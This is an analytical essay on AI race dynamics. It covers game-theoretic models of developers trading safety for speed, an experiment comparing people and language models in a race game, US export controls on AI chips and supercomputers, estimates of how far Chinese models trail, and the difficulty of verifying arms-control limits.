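Better information about a rival can end a race only if each side would hold back once it knew the other was holding back. Whether it would depends on what each side stands to win and lose, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, or both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected prize of 50. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning, so its expected prize is 90 and the careful developer's is 10. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each developer loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is 15% if one developer races and 20% if both do. Each developer's payoff is its expected prize minus its expected loss, so a lone racer gets 90 − 0.15L.

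| You | Your rival | Your payoff if L = 150 | If L = 500 | If L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Careful | 67.5 | 15 | −60 |
| Careful | Race | −12.5 | −65 | −140 |
| Race | Race | 20 | −50 | −150 |

When L is 150, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 20 each, though they would get 50 each if both were careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When L is 500, each does best by copying the other, which makes it a stag hunt. When L is 1,000, each does better by being careful, even if the other races.

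Two values of L separate these games. Racing adds 40 to the expected prize whether the rival is careful or already racing. Against a careful rival, it also adds 15 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice only if L is below about 267. If the rival is already racing, it adds only 5 points of risk, so it is the better choice as long as L is below 800.

With L at 150, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the penalty for a violator would have to exceed the 17.5 it gains by racing alone. In a stag hunt, the assurance a developer needs depends on L. With L at 500, it should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that its rival will be careful. With L at 300, it should be careful only if it thinks that chance is more than 83%.

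Since the game depends on beliefs about risk, two developers may disagree about which game they are in. Suppose L is 500 but one developer thinks racing is only a tenth as dangerous as the table assumes. That developer will race whatever the other does. The other would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because the first does. Evidence about the danger might help, but inspections would only confirm that the first developer was racing.

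### How a narrow lead reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, instead of only choosing between care and racing. The teams differ in capability, and safety slows them down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

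Suppose all competitors can see each other's capabilities. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the leader's capability advantage, d. It will cut safety that far unless the extra risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of winning. The highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to do so is d/e, where e is the level of enmity, or 1 if d is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With half as much enmity, it would choose 0.6.

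More teams usually mean a narrower lead. If teams' capabilities are spread at random over a range of length m, the average gap between the best two of n teams is m/(n + 1). Going from two teams to five halves the average gap, which lowers the leader's safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities makes a disaster more likely. When neither of two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of m/(2e). When capabilities are public, the winner's safety averages only m/(3e), provided m is no larger than e. Knowledge makes the leader more careful if its lead exceeds half of m, but that happens in only a quarter of races.

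These teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Later models relax some of the assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies states that can learn more about a risky technology by waiting to use it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) examines how states invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they are unsure of each other's.

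### When two firms can keep to a safe pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, but it could then happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

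A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises, so if the firms advance together, each one's profits grow at α − β. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of full speed, so racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster, h, and compare it with two cutoffs.

| Danger of racing | What self-interested firms can sustain |
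|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| h between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing, since racing forever no longer pays |

The lower cutoff is what each firm gains when both speed up. If the danger is smaller than that, both firms are better off if both race than if both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and would have no reason to sign an agreement. This differs from the worked example, where the developers compete for a fixed prize and would always prefer mutual care, because here faster progress makes both firms richer. The public could still want the firms to slow down, since they count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, but it would need a law to make them do so.

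Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and h = 0.9 falls between them. By their formulas, two tied firms would each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.34 from racing forever, in units of current profit. A firm slightly ahead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. It would prefer to wait if it expected its rival to slow down too after catching up.

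In this equilibrium, the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its whole lead. To pace development with China on these terms, an American government would have to accept Chinese parity. If capability is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it races forever. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But in a version of the model where the danger grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety knowledge, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research is nearly as fast as development.

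### Punishment and hidden progress

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, developers who face each other repeatedly can also sustain restraint without a court or a treaty, by threatening to race later. Suppose the contest in the worked example, with L at 150, takes place every month, and each developer is careful until the other races, and then races forever. Cheating brings 67.5 instead of 50 in the first month, but 20 instead of 50 in every later month. It is therefore worthwhile only if a developer values next month's payoff at less than 37% of this month's.

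The threat is weaker if cheating stays hidden. If each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, a developer loses overall if it can hide its cheating for nine months but gains if it can hide it for ten. The threat also fails to deter a developer that expects a few months of secret work to win the race for good, because its rival would have no chance to carry it out.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat of this kind can sustain pacing if both firms would rather pace than race and the danger is low enough that they would carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the delay and keeps it even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. When both conditions hold, pacing therefore survives only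 if the delay is short enough.

The longest delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on how dangerous they think racing is. If α, β and g keep the same values and the danger is constant above the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time when h is 0.9 but only 0.09 when h is 0.6. Firms can pace whatever the delay above the upper cutoff, and they race below the lower one even if they can see everything. Prompt information about unreleased models, which embedded evaluators could provide, is therefore most valuable when developers think the danger is moderate.

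That seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information is dangerous, but the results differ because of what a team can do with the information. A team that makes one final decision can respond to a close rival only by cutting safety, whereas a firm that keeps watching can respond if a rival speeds up, and the rival knows this. An agreement should therefore provide continuous information from early on, since a single disclosure shortly before the finish could make both sides hurry.

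### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

In the worked example, a large enough catastrophe makes both developers careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way this may not happen at all. Two countries are about to deploy AGI worth V. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise it costs each country D. Deploying costs I. The leader gets most of the value and the follower a share S, so their expected payoffs are:

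- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows. The country therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)p), however large D is.

Suppose that V is 30, I is 10, p is 80% and the follower gets nothing. A country that considers only whether to go first compares the middle two columns here:

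| D, the cost to each country | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 0 |

In both rows, deploying first has a negative expected value but is still 14 better than following. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100 and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan's condition for the region to exist doesn't follow from these thresholds. Kapelko (2026) derives the correct condition in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. Under that condition, the region exists in a winner-takes-all race whenever there is any expected loss from catastrophe.

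The result depends on leaving out the last column. Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy anyway and at the same risk. In the worked example, a second racer would then add no risk, so no loss would be large enough to deter it. If a country's restraint might lead its rival to hold back as well, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins and found that a large enough loss from misalignment turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, as it does in the worked example. The suicide region therefore better describes two governments that no longer expect restraint from each other than two that are still negotiating.

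Concern about safety can speed up the race, because a developer that believes only it can be trusted with AGI will hurry more as it becomes more worried about catastrophe. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%, it has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 100 and I at 10, it would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing.

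Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could require the leader to deposit money before deploying, and keep it if the leader deploys without a safety certificate. For the leader to take full account of both countries' losses, the deposit would have to be twice D, which is impossible if D is the loss from a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits would still help. Or a treaty could promise the follower a share of the winnings. In the example with D at 100, a 40% share would be enough to make the countries wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined. But a country that expects AGI to bring complete dominance may doubt that the winner would keep such a promise.

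Tan also expects verification to calm the early part of a race but not the end, when a country that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that would help companies share data and computing power and spend its fees on safety research. This sharing would speed up AI development, so the scheme works only if the research it funds improves safety without improving capabilities much.

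### How much a common rule could slow the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race among three companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Finishing early improves a company's odds of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe caused by any company would destroy the value of all three.

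| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

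The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, set the racing companies' share at 50%, and then calculated how strongly the companies must want to finish first to choose that share. The other rows show what would follow if those figures were right, so they aren't evidence that the real risk is 75%.

The best common rule is close to a halt, with companies using almost none of their computing power for capability research. Capability still advances, because computing power doubles every six months and stronger models speed up the research. Gan chose the rule to maximise the companies' own expected value, so it doesn't account for customers who would benefit from better AI sooner or everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

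Gan explains the gap by calculating how much danger another month of delay must remove to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 points of danger in his units, which makes up for getting the profits a month later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. It counts only the danger that its own research adds to its own risk, a third of the total, which raises the requirement to 0.75. Fear of losing the commercial prize adds the other 7.5, assuming a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

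If that fear is the main cause, rules that make finishing first less valuable could help a great deal. This conclusion is uncertain because the estimated effect depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes and on the assumed risk of full-speed development. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39% if he first makes each company count all the danger its research adds, for an average of 65%. The average falls to 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. If the risk is below about 12%, no amount of competition for the prize makes companies in the model choose the 50% share.

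One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If a single company cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule produces. This is still more hopeful than Tan's result, in which waiting alone doesn't reduce the risk at all.

If the companies published every discovery immediately, they would slow down just as much as under the common rule. No company could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and each would fully share the danger its research added to. Real open-weight releases come late and leave out much of the research. They also reach foreign developers, whom Gan does not model.

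Gan then considers the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company can still choose its own speed. If audits led each company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies would use all the rest for capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on research, the risk would fall to 4%. Gan does not model how many dangerous systems the audits would catch.

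### People and language models in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race. In each round, two players secretly chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

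A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the race's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no such risk. The game therefore tests whether people will risk their own ruin to win, not whether they will risk a catastrophe that everyone shares.

Before the experiment, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no clear difference. In an evolutionary model of the same game, where successful strategies spread through a population, Unsafe choices fell from 98% at the lower risk to 2% at the higher. In further analysis of the experiment, people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

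Raising the maximum risk may have had so little effect partly because a player could win while taking far less than the maximum. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win a nine-round race. Even at the 90% setting, that choice brings only a 10% risk of losing everything, and an expected score of about 99 instead of 59. A developer could reason the same way about cutting one corner just before a release.

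Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models and compared them with 340 of the human players. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The models' play also varied less than people's. A computer analysis sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe ones.

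Instructions could override these tendencies. The researchers told each model to play an executive with a given appetite for risk, and changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own appetite for risk, measured with a paid gamble before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not give the same test to the seven models they compared with people. Their results are therefore poor evidence of how an AI company would behave, or even of how the same models would behave with different instructions.

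Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, though Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model might suggest that it would. But the rewards for each choice also changed with group size, so these games did not isolate the effect of adding players.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only one kind of player, competing as equals in a single race. They therefore cannot be used to compare the benefits of a domestic law that slows every American company with the disadvantage it would create in the contest with China.

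The players also cannot cut off a rival's supply of chips or sabotage its data centres. Either ability would change the payoffs, by making cheating less attractive or giving a country that feared an attack a reason to finish sooner.

Tan's results depend heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the follower got a quarter of the value, AGI would have to be worth twice as much before a country rushed to deploy it. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that assumption for countries, but a company that came second could still go bankrupt.

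Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan's equations allow stronger models to change how productive safety research is, but he leaves that effect out of his calculations. If Amodei is right that researchers learn most from the newest models, slowing development would also slow safety research to some extent, and a delay would achieve less than Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's figures suggest. A delay would achieve more than they suggest if governments used it to pay for much more safety research.

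The players in most of these models also agree about how dangerous the technology is. Real developers and governments disagree, and they have reasons to hide what they think. A company seeking investment may play down the risk, while one that wants its rivals to slow down may exaggerate it. Negotiators would have to rely partly on statements meant to influence them when judging whether the other side was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

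## Whether denying a rival chips and supercomputers slows it

In most formal models of the race, a player can slow only itself, but a government can also try to slow its rival with export controls. If the controls work well enough, the United States could win the race, or at least gain time, without China's consent. Governments have used export controls on computers this way since the early Cold War.

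### Supercomputers, from the Soviet bloc to China

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The embargo covered powerful computers because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell its Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service.

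The embargo was only one reason the Soviet bloc stayed years behind in computing. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, instead of relying on their own designs. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying gave Soviet engineers access to Western software but tied them to an old design.

Officials defined a controlled computer largely by its speed, and ordinary machines kept exceeding the limit. After CoCom dissolved in 1994, the United States kept its own limits. In 1996 civilian buyers in Russia and China could get machines of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without an individual licence. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, having doubled about every 15 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because the old limit would soon have covered computers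 sold in ordinary shops. Buyers could also link many slow machines into a fast one.

Tianhe-2, built by a Chinese military university, became the world's fastest listed supercomputer in 2013 and ran on Intel processors. In 2015 the US government refused to license more Intel processors for an upgrade, citing a link to nuclear weapons research. The upgrade was supposed to bring Tianhe-2 to about 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). It reached 61 petaflops in 2018, using Chinese accelerator chips.

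In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which ran at 93 petaflops on Chinese processors, nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. The refusal did not start China's effort to build supercomputers with its own chips, though people often cite TaihuLight as proof that the refusal backfired. China had already run a smaller supercomputer on an earlier chip from the same family in 2011, and the little over a year between the refusal and the unveiling was too short to design a new processor and build a machine with 40,960 of them. The refusal delayed one machine by about three years and gave Chinese officials a good argument for funding others.

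Both machines topped the TOP500, a list that ranks computers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. This speed is a poor measure of how well they do other work. Tianhe-2 still beat TaihuLight on a benchmark that depends more on moving data. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. The list also leaves out most of the largest AI data centres because entry is voluntary.

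By 2021 China had reportedly built two supercomputers capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, about a year before an American machine passed that speed on the TOP500 list. China submitted neither to the list and has given no official reason, but researchers abroad generally think it wanted to avoid more sanctions. The timing fits, because the United States had added Chinese supercomputer makers and centres to its trade blacklist in 2019 and again in April 2021.

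These machines show that a determined government can build a few supercomputers without American processors. AI companies have a harder problem because they need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and have to run them cheaply enough to sell a service.

### Controls on AI chips

The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". The rules also covered chipmaking equipment, since China could otherwise have made its own replacements. They relied on a chokepoint, a stage of production that few companies can perform. Only ASML, for example, sold the most advanced lithography machines.

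| Date | Change in the American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips that exceed limits on both computing speed and data-link speed need a licence. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower links, for China. |
| October 2023 | Officials drop the test of link speed, which stops sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the weaker H20. |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule would require licences worldwide. The government never enforces it. |
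| April–July 2025 | Officials block the H20, then agree to let sales resume. |
| January 2026 | Officials start to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | Chips for foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies need a licence. |

The reversals have partly been about China's effort to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials came to think that selling the H200 while holding back newer designs could slow that effort. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the conditions of sale were that independent testers examine the chips in the United States, that exporters certify that American customers would not face shortages, and that the government charge a 25% tariff.

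China then turned most of the chips away. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that buyers held back after guidance from Beijing, which was promoting domestic chips and feared hidden vulnerabilities in hardware that had passed through the United States. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026. But about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

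Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, planned to produce about 600,000 of its best model in 2026. If Huawei met that target, Beijing was keeping out about as many Nvidia H200s as Huawei made of its best chip, and the H200 was faster. Outsiders don't know China's real output. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Bloomberg's figures implied about 300,000 of the best model alone.

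Chinese companies have also obtained chips illegally and rented others abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

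The November rule is mainly about such rentals. The rule treats remote access as a form of diversion comparable to shipping the chips to China, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores nearly 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s or H200s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

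The threshold is low by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V4 Pro model. A data centre at the threshold, using 16-bit arithmetic, would need five months for the same run even if its chips ran at their theoretical top speed, which real training never reaches. A company could still rent just under the threshold from several unconnected providers, though splitting one training run among them would be difficult.

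### How far Chinese models trail

Three organisations have published estimates of the gap. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses its own selection of tests, including some that developers cannot see. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures skill at cyberattacks and published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

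| Estimate | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese models, general capability | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

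Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but they are an imperfect stand-in for all Chinese models because Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases. The four-month figure is also on the low side, because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that American companies don't always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger.

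Part of the disagreement over how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from how people measure the lag. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, just above GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and below Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The lag can therefore be given as eight months, counting from the release of the model Kimi matched, or five, counting from the release of the one it failed to match.

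CAISI's result depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro is about two months behind American models by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI found it close to the best model, GPT-5.5, in mathematics, but far behind in abstract reasoning (46% to GPT-5.5's 79%) and cyber tasks (32% to 71%). Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

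CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. Its report shows the gap widening over time, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap is fairly constant in an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one from just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models in 2025. It warns that these results don't measure other skills, and that the longer test used only a few networks, none with active defenders.

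AISI also compared GLM-5.2 with models that predate an unusually large jump in April by two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, did not match that jump. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the American models did so for about 20. When progress speeds up, even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do.

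### Copying as a substitute for chips

The gap is small considering how much more computing power American companies have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. It discusses whether companies with much less compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods or using distillation. According to the newsletter, the first two probably don't help them much more than they help richer rivals, who also use both.

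Distillation is more promising, because only the trailing company gains much from it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" ways, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

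Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of text from Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a company reach a given capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, but it admits the evidence is thin.

The published figures for V4 Pro are consistent with that. CAISI rates it about level with GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about seven times as much as V4 Pro. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, eight months of general progress would account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about three could come from distillation and DeepSeek's own engineering, or from error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI calls speculative.

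Distillation is more useful for keeping up with the leading developers than for overtaking them. Chinese developers cannot copy a model that its maker keeps private, and Epoch AI expects that they will have to do their own large-scale training by trial and error to match the best reasoning models. American companies also restrict access to their models. OpenAI has blocked developers in China since 2024, and Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms since September 2025, but determined users can evade these restrictions through resellers and false accounts.

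American export law does little to stop distillation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule formally removed the control on exporting the weights of advanced models. That control would not have stopped distillation anyway, because a developer can distil a model from its answers without obtaining the weights.

### Time gained or independence gained

Supporters of export controls say the controls have delayed China's progress. Critics say they have pushed China to build an industry that will make it independent of foreign suppliers. Both could be right if the controls slow China at first but make it more self-sufficient in later years.

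Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls reduce China's chip imports by 700,000 a year, but also lead domestic factories to make 100,000 extra chips in the first year, 200,000 in the second, and so on. The extra production would not equal the lost imports until the seventh year, and China would not make up its accumulated loss until the thirteenth. The controls would therefore help the United States if the race were decided within five years, but may help China if it lasts for decades.

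Separating the two readings would require comparing all the computing power Chinese developers get under the controls, including from smuggled, rented and domestic chips, with what they would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe the latter. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, so part of the Chinese chip industry's growth since 2022 would have happened anyway. The best available substitute is to look at what changed when Washington changed its rules. If the controls were the main reason for buying Chinese chips, demand for those chips should weaken when American ones become available.

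The H200 offer came close to such a test, and Beijing chose to protect its own chipmakers. By 2026, at least, its pursuit of independence no longer depended on Washington refusing to sell. The controls may still have caused that pursuit, since a government that has been cut off before has good reason to expect it again. But Beijing's choice also caused some of the current shortage. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could reach nine months, and names export controls, chip technology that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation as causes. Because all three contribute, a wider gap would not show how much was due to the chip controls.

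The evidence favours a modest version of the first reading. Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals, and Epoch AI regards compute as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. The head of Zhipu AI has said the gap may be widening. But controls have not stopped Chinese models from following within months. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about what happens after that. A lead of four to eight months would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work.

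### Whether controls help an agreement

Washington could offer to relax its controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. The H200 episode suggests that older chips would not be enough, so it would probably have to offer its newest chips or the machines that make them. The offer also loses value as Huawei's chips improve. A government that wants the largest possible lead cannot easily trade the controls away, because it would be giving up that lead.

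Controls could also make an agreement easier to check. The November rule requires ownership records from exporters and data centres, and these would help inspectors too, though only for chips that pass through the American-led supply chain. Selling Nvidia chips to China would keep more of its computing power in those records, but would also increase that power. Driving Chinese companies to Huawei reduces China's computing power but leaves less of it in the records.

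The controls have already damaged trust. Chinese officials feared that American inspectors could tamper with the H200, which is a bad sign for any treaty that would put monitoring devices on chips. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The supercomputer sanctions may have done more lasting damage, because China used to publish the speed and design of its largest computers voluntarily, and negotiators would now have to bargain for that information.

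## Whether cheating on a limit could be detected

Chinese officials worried that the United States could tamper with H200 chips while examining them. Negotiators face the same problem with most weapons, because access that lets one country check another's promises may also help it attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the main obstacle to arms control.

### Why states refuse inspections

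In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement has to satisfy two conditions. The risk of being caught cheating must be high enough that the inspected state prefers to comply. But monitoring must not give the inspecting state such an advantage that it prefers to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no amount of monitoring satisfies both conditions.

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide, but feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments therefore never became confident that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers still managed to limit battleships,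 which spies could count without inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested their idea of a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's civilian and military uses are both widespread and hard to tell apart. Of the 24 military technologies they studied, five were in this zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Of these five, states agreed to limit only biotechnology, in a convention with serious verification problems.

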